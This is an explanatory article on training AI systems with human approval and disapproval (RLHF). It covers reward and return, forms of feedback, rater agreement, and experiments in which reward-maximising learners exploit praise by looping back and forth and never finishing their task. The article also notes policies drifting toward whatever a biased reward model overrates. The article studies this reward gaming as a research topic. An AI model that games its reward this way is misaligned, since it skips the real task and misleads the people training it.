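# Training AI Systems with Human Approval and Disapproval

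## Rewards, policies and human judgements

Training with human approval and disapproval is a family of machine-learning methods in which people judge a system's behaviour and an algorithm adjusts the system to earn better judgements. The judgement can be a button press while a program plays a game, or a choice between two chatbot answers. Nobody has to write down what makes the behaviour good. Most of these methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a high numerical score. Researchers usually call them reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The release of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained this way, made the technique famous. It is now one of several stages in training a language model (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

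### A thermostat that learns

Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step, the room is in some state $s$, here its temperature, and the thermostat takes an action $a$, either heater on or heater off. The thermostat cannot change how fast the room then warms or cools. Suppose the room gains 3 degrees in a step with the heater on and loses 3 in a step with it off.

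A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule for choosing actions, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. One sensible policy switches the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise, so $\pi(\text{on} \mid 65) = 1$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each step. Here the reward is 1 if the step leaves the room within 2 degrees of the target and 0 if not. Heating at 65°F takes the room to 68°F, so the reward is 1.

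What the thermostat has to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually counted for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Starting from 65°F, the sensible policy takes the room to 68°F, then alternates between 71°F and 68°F forever, earning a reward of 1 at each step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. With $\gamma = 0$, the return is 1 because only the first reward counts.

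The action value $Q$ is the return to expect after taking one particular action and following the policy from then on. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, give it as

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, and $V^{\pi}(s')$, the state value, is the return to expect from there. Heating at 65°F has an action value of $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. Leaving the heater off lets the room drop to 62°F, and the next step only brings it back to 65, so two steps pass without reward and the action value is $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$.

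The discount factor can affect which action a learner prefers. At 62°F, a step of heating raises the temperature only to 65°F and earns no reward, and a step without heating earns none either. A myopic learner, with $\gamma = 0$, therefore has no reason to prefer either action. With $\gamma = 0.9$, heating is worth 9 and not heating is worth about 7.3.

The advantage is the action value minus the state value, $A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$. It measures how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average. At 65°F the sensible policy always heats, so heating has an advantage of 0 and leaving the heater off has an advantage of −1.9. The same action can have a different advantage under another policy, even though its effect on the room is the same. If a worse policy tosses a coin at 65°F and follows the sensible rule everywhere else, its state value at 65°F is only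 about 8.4, and heating has an advantage of about +1.6.

The thermostat is not given any of these values. It starts by switching the heater on or off more or less at random and improves over many attempts. Some algorithms keep running estimates of $Q$ and pick the action with the highest estimate. Others adjust the policy's probabilities directly, making actions more likely when high returns followed them. Many combine the two approaches.

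### A language model in the same frame

These terms apply to a language model in a simpler form. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the model is the policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible answer. The model receives one judgement, after the answer is complete. The next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the answer, so the model does not need to plan across a chain of states. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where each pull gives one payout. The action value is then just the answer's score. If a model's answers to some prompt average 5 out of 10 and one of them gets 7, that answer has an advantage of +2.

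*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) also gives a finer-grained, token-by-token description, in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward comes only when the answer is complete. Discounting would give early tokens too little credit here. If a 200-token answer scores 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first token gets credit for $0.9^{199}$ of that, less than a billionth, though the opening words may well have determined whether the answer was good. Lambert notes that implementations usually set $\gamma = 1$, which treats all the tokens as parts of one action.

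A language model also has a head start over the thermostat, because it can already write before this training begins. Treating its task as a single step is a simplification, since a conversation with many turns has many steps and can be modeled that way.

### What counts as evaluative feedback

In the thermostat task, a one-line program supplies the reward. In evaluative feedback, a person does this instead. The evaluator looks at something the system has done and indicates only how good it was.

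People can also teach an AI system by demonstration, instruction or correction. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a household robot that has to learn where its new owners want things stored. Suppose it has just put a wine glass in with the saucepans. The owner could give a demonstration by putting the glass in the right cabinet herself while the robot records the movement. She could give an instruction by telling it, before it picks up the next glass, that glasses go in the cabinet. Saying only "no" after the mistake would be evaluative feedback. Saying "no, the cabinet" would be a correction, which Najar and Chetouani distinguish from evaluative feedback because it also supplies the right action.

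A coded reward, by contrast, is a hand-written program. The manufacturer might ship the robot with one that checks each object's position against a list of permitted places. The program can score any number of steps with nobody watching, but it covers only what its author thought of. For language models, a coded reward can compare the final line of a mathematical answer with the known solution.

A bare "no" carries little information. When a robot tries the saucepan cupboard, a "no" rules out only that cupboard, so the robot must keep exploring until it hears a "yes". But this kind of feedback requires little skill from the person, who has to recognise good behaviour but need not be able to produce it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the evaluator to a sports coach, who typically cannot perform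 at the athlete's level but can still give useful feedback.

People do not always follow these definitions. Najar and Chetouani describe experiments by Thomaz and Breazeal in which trainers who had only a feedback channel also used it to guide the agent's next actions. The algorithm treated every signal as feedback on past actions, so the agent learned less well. Learning improved significantly once the trainers had a separate channel for guidance.

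### Approving, rating and comparing

Evaluative feedback comes in three forms. An evaluator can approve or disapprove of a single behaviour, and an algorithm typically stores this judgement as +1 or −1. She can rate the behaviour on a scale, with a number between −1 and 1 or a mark out of five. Or she can compare two behaviours and choose the better one.

To approve or rate an answer, an evaluator has to supply her own standard and apply it consistently. Someone who gives a decent answer 4 out of 5 in the morning may give an equally good one a 3 in the afternoon, after reading better ones. In a comparison, the other item is the standard. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017) found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains and equally useful for learning what they wanted. This is plausible for a simulated body with many joints, where,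 as *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) points out, it is hard to tell whether a particular movement in a given position was good. It is much easier to judge which of two short clips looks better.

Comparisons also have drawbacks. A forced choice between two items yields at most one bit of information, while a five-point rating can yield a little over two. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that with so little information per label, a model of people's preferences can learn to favor a feature that happened to appear in the preferred clips but wasn't the reason people preferred them. Two clips may also not be comparable if the robot starts in different rooms or is doing different jobs. As partial remedies, some interfaces let evaluators mark a pair as equal or skip it as incomparable, and others have them rank several items, since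 a ranking of four answers provides six pairwise comparisons.

A judgement in any of the three forms can cover anything from a single step to a whole episode. When evaluators judge single steps, it is clear which action each judgement concerns, but giving thousands of them is tedious. Judging a whole episode lets evaluators see the outcome, but the algorithm must then work out which steps deserved the praise, which researchers call the credit assignment problem.

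### Where the judgement enters training

Training can use a human judgement as the reward itself, as a direct correction to the policy, or as data for a reward model, which is trained to predict how people would score new behaviour.

Using the human judgement as the reward requires the least change to standard reinforcement learning. The judgement either replaces the coded reward or is added to it, giving $R' = R + R^h$, where $R^h$ is the human part. The learner then maximises return as before, so praise for one step also raises the value of the steps that led to it. The discount factor determines how far back that credit reaches. With $\gamma = 0$, the action value reduces to $Q = R$, and the judgement becomes a direct rating of the action. Najar and Chetouani trace this interpretation to Dorigo and Colombetti's work in 1994.

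A direct correction to the policy does without rewards and returns. Suppose the policy stores a preference $w(s,a)$ for each action and turns the preferences into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{w(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{w(s,b)}}$$

The simplest correction that Najar and Chetouani describe adds the feedback $f$, multiplied by a step size $\alpha$, to the preference for the action just taken: $w \leftarrow w + \alpha f$. The coin-tossing thermostat starts at 65°F with both preferences at 0, so it heats half the time. With a step size of 1, if it heats and the owner approves ($f = 1$), the preference for heating rises to 1 and the probability of heating rises to about 73%. If the owner says "bad" instead ($f = -1$), the probability falls to about 27%.

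Neither method works well for a learner that needs a great deal of practice. Christiano and colleagues judged human feedback prohibitively expensive as a direct reward for systems that require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The learner would also have to stop and wait for each judgement. A reward model avoids both problems. People judge a small sample of behaviour, and the model learns to predict their judgements. The reinforcement learning algorithm trains against these predictions as fast as the computer allows, while the evaluators continue labelling at their own pace. The drawback is that the policy learns from an estimate of what people think.

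The form of the feedback limits how it can be used. An approval or a rating is already a number and can serve in any of these ways. A comparison does not give either item its own score, so it cannot be used directly as a reward. Most work on comparisons therefore fits a reward model to them first. For language models, some algorithms instead adjust the policy directly from the pairs. One of these is direct preference optimisation, from which Lambert derives the others.

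The standard example of why human judgements are useful in training is the backflip that Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot. Anyone shown two clips of the robot can pick the one that looks more like a backflip, but it is hard to write a formula over the robot's positions and speeds that gives a high score only to a backflip. *Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's blog post about the work, calls the task "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The robot learned it from about 900 choices that an evaluator made between pairs of clips.

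## Which requirements suit human feedback

The evaluator who taught the simulated robot its backflip only had to recognise a backflip, not define or perform one. These abilities have to be distinguished in training because each supplies different data. Stating a requirement exactly gives a reward function, meeting it gives demonstrations, and recognising when it is met gives evaluative feedback.

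### Stating, performing and recognising

| Requirement | Can people state it as a formula? | Can they perform it? | Can they recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a list | Yes: the same items, each no smaller than the one before | Yes, slowly | Yes, though a program is better at checking long lists |
| A simulated robot's backflip | Not easily | No | Yes |
| One person's handwriting style | No | Yes, if it is their own | Yes |
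| A considerate tone in a reply | No | Usually | Usually |
| A comfortable drive | In part: limits on braking and swerving | Most drivers can | Yes, from inside the car |
| A good summary | No | Yes, with effort | Yes, after reading the original |
| Secure code | In part: rules against known flaws | Some specialists can | Often not |
| A good ten-year plan | In part: the result it should bring | Nobody reliably | Only years later |

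Sorting needs no human feedback, because a short program can check the result. Feedback is most useful for requirements such as a backflip, the right tone or a good summary, which people can recognise much better than they can define. Secure code and good ten-year plans are also hard to define, but evaluators often can't recognise them either. The difficulty of defining a requirement is therefore not enough reason to train on human judgements.

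### When to demonstrate and when to judge

Demonstration is a better choice than approval and disapproval when people can perform the task well and the system would rarely find good behaviour by chance. For example, someone who wants a computer to imitate her handwriting should write out a page, which shows the slant, spacing and joins of hundreds of letters. If she only approved or disapproved of the system's attempts, and it started with random strokes, it would produce a lot of scribble before anything she could approve.

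Human feedback is also useful when failed attempts are expensive. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) point out in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* that a robotic car cannot take a thousand attempts to learn to drive on mountain roads. They describe ALVINN, an early self-driving car that learned from demonstrations. While a person drove, a computer recorded the camera images and the steering wheel's position, and a neural network then learned to steer from the images.

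Human feedback has an advantage over demonstration when people cannot perform the task. Knox and colleagues mention robots with too many moving parts for a simple controller, and simulated helicopters that only an expert can fly. They also argue that criticising takes less mental effort than operating a robot by remote control.

Training on human feedback can work better than imitation even for tasks people can do themselves, if they are better at judging the work than doing it. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Some of the models only imitated summaries written by the posters. Imitation copies careless summaries along with good ones, and it does not distinguish an invented fact from an unusual synonym. Evaluators preferred one such model's summaries to the posters' own 43% of the time.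 A model a tenth of its size, trained on people's comparisons of summaries, scored 61%. The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which accounted for about 5 percentage points of their scores.

This doesn't show that an hour of judging is worth more than an hour of writing, because the researchers did not collect an equal amount of careful demonstrations. They suggest that driving may be similar and that a car trained to imitate people could be much less safe than one trained on human preferences, but they did not test this.

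Developers can also combine demonstrations with human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, then trained it further using people's rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Their labellers preferred the model trained with both methods to the one trained only on demonstrations, and preferred either to the original GPT-3.

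Knox and colleagues observed that trainers rarely have one exact policy in mind and will accept any of several that are good enough. A demonstration shows only one way of doing the task, and a reward function may be unable to describe all the acceptable policies.

### Two meanings of "hard to specify"

A requirement can be hard to specify because no reward function of the standard kind captures it, or because one does but nobody knows how to write it.

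The standard kind of reward function is a Markov reward function, which scores each step from the current state and action alone, as the thermostat's reward did. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that some tasks have no such reward function. In one version of the result, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward function captures the task if every acceptable policy earns the highest possible return and every other policy earns less. The counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state.

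A cleaning robot can illustrate this. It alternates forever between the kitchen and the bathroom, and carries a red cloth and a blue one. For hygiene, its owner wants a different cloth in each room, but she does not care which cloth goes where. The state is simply the room. Let $k_x$ be the reward for using cloth $x$ in the kitchen and $b_y$ the reward for using cloth $y$ in the bathroom. Starting in the kitchen, the return is

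$$G(x,y) = k_x + \gamma b_y + \gamma^2 k_x + \gamma^3 b_y + \dots = \frac{k_x + \gamma b_y}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Adding up the returns of the two hygienic routines gives the same total as adding up the two unhygienic ones, because each total contains all four rewards once:

$$G(\text{red},\text{blue}) + G(\text{blue},\text{red}) = G(\text{red},\text{red}) + G(\text{blue},\text{blue})$$

Suppose both hygienic routines earn the highest possible return, $M$. The returns of the two unhygienic routines then also add up to $2M$. Neither can earn more than $M$, so both earn exactly $M$, and the robot has no reason to prefer hygiene. If the owner instead gives 1 point for using the red cloth in the kitchen and 1 point for using the blue cloth in the bathroom, that routine earns the most. But the reverse, which is just as hygienic, earns nothing, while using one cloth in both rooms earns 1 point.

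*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general reason, which is that any mixture of two optimal policies must itself be optimal. The robot can combine the kitchen rule from one hygienic routine with the bathroom rule from the other and end up using the same cloth in both rooms. The requirement "always go in the same direction" fails in the same way on a grid where the state is the agent's position.

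The owner can easily avoid the problem. She can pick one hygienic routine and reward only that, or add the last cloth used to the state and reward the robot for switching cloths. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that the limits found by Abel and colleagues apply to rewards on the same state space. Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm for known environments with finitely many states, which either finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists.

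Human feedback alone does not remove the limit. A person who watches the robot clean both rooms can see whether it changed cloths. But if the algorithm turns her judgments into scores for single states and actions, the equation above applies to those scores too. The reward model needs enough of the history as input. This is rarely a problem for language models, since the reward model's input includes the prompt and the whole answer.

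"Hard to specify" can also mean that a reward function exists but nobody can write it. Abel and colleagues quote earlier work on how hard it is to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. A Markov reward could easily penalize a household robot for each, but the robot's owner would have to know how much a scuff matters compared with a fork, a spill or a minute's delay. Metz and colleagues write that in many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem itself.

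People can struggle to state their standards even in plain words. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts compared pairs of long research reports. A general list of criteria written by people predicted which report the experts preferred 48.8% of the time, no better than chance. Criteria that GPT-5 wrote for each question reached 60.8%, and criteria from a model trained on the experts' choices reached 65.7%. The pairs were hard to judge because the researchers had filtered out weak reports, and the general list may have done poorly partly because of how it was applied. Still, any two experts agreed on 71.4% of the pairs, so they were responding to something the general list missed.

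### Four premises

The case for training on human feedback when nobody can write the reward function rests on four premises:

1. People recognise the wanted behaviour when they see it.
2. They agree with one another enough.
3. They can judge it from what they are shown, in time for training.
4. Their judgements on a sample carry over to new cases.

### Do people recognise it?

Summaries meet this premise fairly well. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits, then showed the old and new versions to other people. These people could recognise quite small improvements, preferring the edited version 84.1% of the time.

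Human feedback is often poorly suited to training a model to write secure code, because reviewers can't always tell whether code is secure. A reviewer can read every line of a program and still miss the flaw that lets an attacker in, and the program may run perfectly until someone exploits it.

Another check is whether people give the same verdict twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 people compared chatbot answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When the first preference was slight, they did so in only 17 of 29 comparisons (58.6%), not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The sample is small, but it suggests that slight preferences often depend more on the moment than on a stable standard. The researchers used only the stronger preferences to test models.

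### Do they agree enough?

Agreement was poor in the earliest work on language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) estimated that a researcher and a paid labeller would choose the same Reddit summary as the best of several only 38% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their labellers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and commented regularly on their work. These labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of two-way comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Ouyang and colleagues covered a much wider range of requests to an assistant. The labellers who produced their training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and those in a separate group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

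These percentages include agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If evaluators pick each side of a two-way comparison equally often, $p_e$ is 0.5, and 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. A kappa of 0 means no agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

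Correcting for chance can sharply lower an agreement score. In one check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use what they remember about a user, one annotator accepted all 200 items and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but kappa, which makes this correction, was 0 because an annotator who said yes to everything would have agreed just as often. The same annotators also marked every acceptable reply in each of 400 situations, and chose exactly the same set 62.0% of the time.

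Experts in newer studies agree no more often than those in older ones, though the material is harder. In *GDPval* (2025), people compared finished work from their own occupations and agreed 71% of the time. The experts who compared research reports agreed at almost the same rate, with a kappa of about 0.4. Their kappa was higher for law and regulation (0.50) than for the arts (0.35). For emotional conversations, *AttuneBench* (2026) reports that three raters agreed on the better reply only 57.6% of the time on average, and one pair agreed no more often than chance.

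Physicians disagree even about single criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether chatbot answers met written medical criteria. The disagreement rate was 22.5% overall and ranged from 19% to 30% depending on the kind of criterion. Because 77% of the judgements were passes, two physicians passing answers at random at that rate would still have agreed about 65% of the time.

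The assumption that expert raters agree fails most clearly in psychiatry. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists practiced together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health on eight five-point scales. Agreement was measured by intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. It was 0.27 overall and below 0.30 on every scale; a common minimum is 0.40. Replies about hallucinations and suicide produced some of the largest disagreements.

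The psychiatrists were applying different standards. One wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, and so gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on the scale for boundaries and disclaimers. Another required only that the reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies that this psychiatrist scored 4, the stricter one scored 163 as 2, and averaging those scores to 3 reflects neither standard.

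Ratings exaggerate some disagreements, because a strict rater and a lenient one can differ on every score and still rank the replies in the same order. Comparing replies directly avoids this. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality by giving scores and by comparing pairs. One expert's scores averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65, and the experts' rankings were closer to the group's consensus when they compared pairs. But comparisons would not settle the psychiatrists' dispute, since the two could still choose differently whenever only one of the replies contained the reminder.

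Three psychiatrists are also a very small sample. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a single expert's ratings of simulated counselling sessions had similarly low reliability, between 0.20 and 0.26 on four of five scales. Two experts did better on a narrower question in *What Users Cannot See* (2026), where they rated emotional-support replies and reached a kappa of 0.80 for soothing, though only 0.40 for endorsing.

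How much agreement is enough depends on why people disagree. If they judge quality in much the same way but make random errors, collecting more judgements will average the errors out. The counselling experts' reliability on the same four scales rose to about 0.8 when the researchers averaged ratings from 8 to 10 experts, although they treat that figure as descriptive only. If people hold different standards, more judgements only make the average of those standards more precise. Someone then has to decide whose standard the system should follow, or the choice of evaluators may settle it by default.

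### Can they judge it in time?

A summary of a Reddit post meets this premise. The post and the summary fit on one screen, and the evaluator needs nothing else to judge immediately how well the summary conveys the post to someone who has not read it.

Human feedback suits the requirement that a drive be comfortable if the evaluator rides in the car, where she can feel the jolts. An evaluator who only watches a video of the drive has to guess how comfortable it was.

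Ouyang and colleagues first asked labellers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guesswork about how people would use the answer. Toxic text from a public chatbot does harm, for example, but the same text can help someone train a program to detect toxicity. The researchers instead asked questions that labellers could answer from the text itself, such as whether it contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. These questions are easier to answer, but they measure harm only indirectly. Jafari and colleagues describe a similar problem in mental health, where the effects of a reply may take months to appear and depend on facts about the user that the evaluator cannot see.

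A ten-year plan is the extreme case. An evaluator can judge today whether the plan is clear and coherent, but its quality depends largely on what happens later, so her rating is a forecast. Experts' forecasts may differ widely. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of only 0.158 between pairs of the 16 experts who rated managerial advice, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Waiting for the results would give a sounder judgement, but it would take ten years and yield only one judgement per plan.

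Even when the evaluator has all the information, judging can take too long. The experts in *GDPval* took over an hour on average for each comparison. At that pace, a single comparison for each of the 33,000 prompts Ouyang and colleagues used would take one person more than 16 years of full-time work.

### Do the judgements carry over?

The last premise matters because people judge only a small fraction of what a system does. Evidence supports it well among similar people. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of labellers in the left-out group 69.6% of the time. But all the labellers worked on the same project, so the result is weak evidence about the wider public.

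Judgements can also carry over to new material. Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model only on summaries of Reddit posts, then tested it on news articles. Its choices matched the labellers' 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with each other (66.9%).

The same reward model also shows how the premise can fail. It had learned a bias toward long summaries. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The model did well on average but was much less reliable on this kind of edit. Training a policy to maximise the predicted score can make this worse, because the policy will move toward whatever the reward model overrates.

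Some judgements shouldn't carry over to new settings at all. For example, a robot that has learned where one family keeps its wine glasses has to ask again in another family's home.

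## Is approval a reward or a comment?

Suppose a household robot puts a wine glass in the right cabinet and its owner says "good". The training algorithm can treat "good" as a reward for the robot to accumulate, or as a comment that the glass is in the right place. If it is a reward and every correct placement brings one, the robot can collect more by taking the glass out and putting it back. Doing this gains nothing if "good" is a comment, because the robot has already learned where the glass goes.

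Reinforcement learning algorithms normally treat feedback as a reward, but people seem to mean it mostly as a comment. This mismatch can stop a system from ever finishing its task. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the two readings with a two-year-old whose parents give him candy for using the toilet. He could conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that it is the right thing to do.

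### Two models of a learner

Ho and colleagues turned each reading into a mathematical model. In both models, the learner takes an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the teacher responds with feedback $f_t$, a number between −1 and 1.

The reward-maximising learner uses the feedback as the reward in its action value:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = f_t + \max_{\pi} E_{\pi}\left[\gamma f_{t+1} + \gamma^2 f_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t, a_t\right]$$

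The learner then takes the action with the highest $Q$. The maximum means that $Q$ is calculated as if the learner will collect as much feedback as it can from the next step on.

The action-signalling learner does not add feedback up. It assumes that the teacher has a target policy $\pi^*$ in mind, and it treats each judgement as evidence about what that policy is. It begins with a prior probability $P(\pi^*)$ for every policy the teacher might want, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

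$$P(\pi^* \mid h_t) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_{i=0}^{t} P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history of states, actions and feedback so far. Each factor in the product is the probability that the teacher would have given that feedback if $\pi^*$ were the target. The learner then takes the action that is most likely to be correct:

$$\pi_{AS}(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_{\pi^*} P(a \mid \pi^*, s)\, P(\pi^* \mid h_t)$$

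where $P(a \mid \pi^*, s)$ is 1 if the policy $\pi^*$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 if it does not.

To use this model, the learner needs an assumption about how teachers give feedback. Ho and colleagues used

$$p(f \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta f}}, \qquad p(f \mid \text{incorrect}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta f}}$$

with $\beta = 2$. Feedback of +1 is then about 7.4 times as likely after a correct action as after an incorrect one, while feedback of 0 is equally likely after either and so carries no information. Suppose a learner comes to a fork and initially considers left and right equally likely to be correct. If it goes left and gets +1, the probability that left is correct rises to 88%. A second +1 raises it to 98%. More praise would only make the learner more certain, so it has no reason to keep returning to the fork.

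The two models predict the same behavior when the task is a single choice, such as which lever to press, because both learners pick the lever that earned praise. A language model that receives one score for a whole answer is also making a single choice, so the distinction matters little there. It matters when a task has many steps and the learner's actions affect how much more feedback it gets.

### Praise for going in circles

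Suppose an agent stands one step from its goal. Its teacher gives +1 for each step forward and 0 for each step back, and reaching the goal ends the task. An action-signalling learner infers from this feedback that forward is correct and walks into the goal.

For a reward-maximising learner, entering the goal is worth 1, because no more praise can follow. If the learner instead steps back and forth forever, it earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The return is

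$$\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Cycling is worth more than 1, the value of finishing, once $\gamma$ is above about 0.618. The teacher can stop the cycling by punishing steps back. If each step back earns $-p$, cycling is worth $(\gamma - p)/(1-\gamma^2)$, so finishing is better only if $p$ is greater than $\gamma + \gamma^2 - 1$.

| Discount factor | Value of entering the goal | Value of cycling forever | Penalty per step back at which cycling stops paying |
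|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | None needed |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.37 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 49.7 | 0.97 |

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty for a step back has to be almost as large as the reward for a step forward. The teacher could instead increase the reward for reaching the goal, but it would have to be about 50 times the reward for an ordinary step. A time limit does not solve the problem, since the learner can go back and forth until just before time runs out and then enter the goal. The teacher could reward only arrival at the goal, but then the learner gets no help finding it.

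A positive reward cycle is a loop of actions that earns net praise each time round. Net praise does not always make cycling the better option, as the first row of the table shows. Ho and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition, which requires the loop to depart from the target policy and earn a higher return than following it would. They prove that if a teacher's fixed pattern of feedback contains such a loop, a reward-maximising learner will not end up with the target policy, because the learner settles on whatever behaviour earns the most and the loop earns more than the target policy.

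### Teaching virtual dogs

Positive reward cycles, which are loops of actions that earn a learner net positive feedback each time it repeats them, can be used to test whether people mean their feedback as a reward or a comment. People who mean it as a reward should avoid creating these cycles, or at least remove them when a learner exploits them, while people who are only commenting have no reason to think about them.

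Ho and colleagues had people teach a virtual dog to walk to a house on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog started in the bottom left corner, and the house was in the top right. The dog had to follow a path (up, up, right, right) and stay out of the garden, which covered the other four tiles. Participants gave feedback on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

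In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 single moves that together covered every possible move. Each move was made by a different dog. Thirty-six of the participants gave feedback that contained a positive reward cycle. For loops through the garden, which mix punishment and reward, the researchers asked participants whether a dog would prefer such a mixture to no feedback. They counted a loop of this kind only if the participant's answers implied that a dog would like it.

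One of these loops went up the path and returned to the start through the garden. It included two steps into garden tiles, but also three correct steps along the path and one step out of the garden. A dog that walked this loop would have earned a net reward of +1.20 on average.

Most participants followed one of two strategies. Fifteen, on average, praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the action-signalling model assumes. Another 16 tended to praise any move that kept the dog on the path, even in the wrong direction, which neither hypothesis had predicted. Most of this group had mentioned the house when asked what the dog should learn, so they had generally understood the task. Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been teaching the task in stages, starting with "stay on the path".

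Praising every move on the path makes cycling even more attractive. If a step back earns +1 in the earlier example, going back and forth is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is more than 1 for any $\gamma$ above 0. A myopic learner would not cycle for the sake of future praise, but it would have no reason to prefer stepping forward to stepping back.

The slider mixed physical rewards and punishments with verbal ones, so people might have intended the treats as rewards and the praise as comments. To check this, the researchers gave 40 new participants a scale with only physical feedback, such as a shock or a rub, and gave another 40 a scale with only scolding and praise. The results were almost the same, with 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group creating positive reward cycles.

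People might still remove the cycles once a dog has learned the task. In the second set of experiments, each participant taught one dog, which was programmed to improve regardless of the feedback it received. When the dog walked the six-step loop through the garden after two days of perfect performance, 37 participants gave it a net +0.67 on average. In a longer version with 41 participants and seven perfect days, the average fell to +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. People still praised the intermediate steps, but less than before. This is weaker evidence that they ignore incentives, since with enough training this loop may stop earning a net positive reward. Shorter loops along the path could still earn one, but the researchers did not test them.

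The third set of experiments used real learning algorithms. In each of three studies, 180 people taught one of six learners, four reward-maximising and two action-signalling. The learner was a dog in two studies and, in the third, a virtual four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

People could teach all the learners to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at teaching the whole task to the action-signalling ones. The reward-maximising learners often walked back and forth collecting praise and never entered the house. Their teachers could see this, yet they did not reduce praise for the intermediate steps any more than the other teachers did. In one study, teachers gave more of this praise to the learners that could plan ahead, which were the best at exploiting it. In general, the better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the harder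 it was to teach.

The reward-maximising learners could learn the task. The researchers also ran simulated teachers, which punished steps into the garden or backwards along the path and gave a large reward for entering the house. All six learners learned the task from this feedback within the time the human teachers had. The failures therefore came from a mismatch between the learners and the feedback that people naturally gave.

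These experiments involved imaginary dogs and children on one small grid, and the researchers designed the task so that sensible comments would create a positive reward cycle. People might give robots different feedback, although Ho and colleagues note that such cycles are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning. They also acknowledge that the two readings can mix. Praise seems to work as a way to say "correct" partly because it is pleasant to receive.

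### Judging a step against past behaviour

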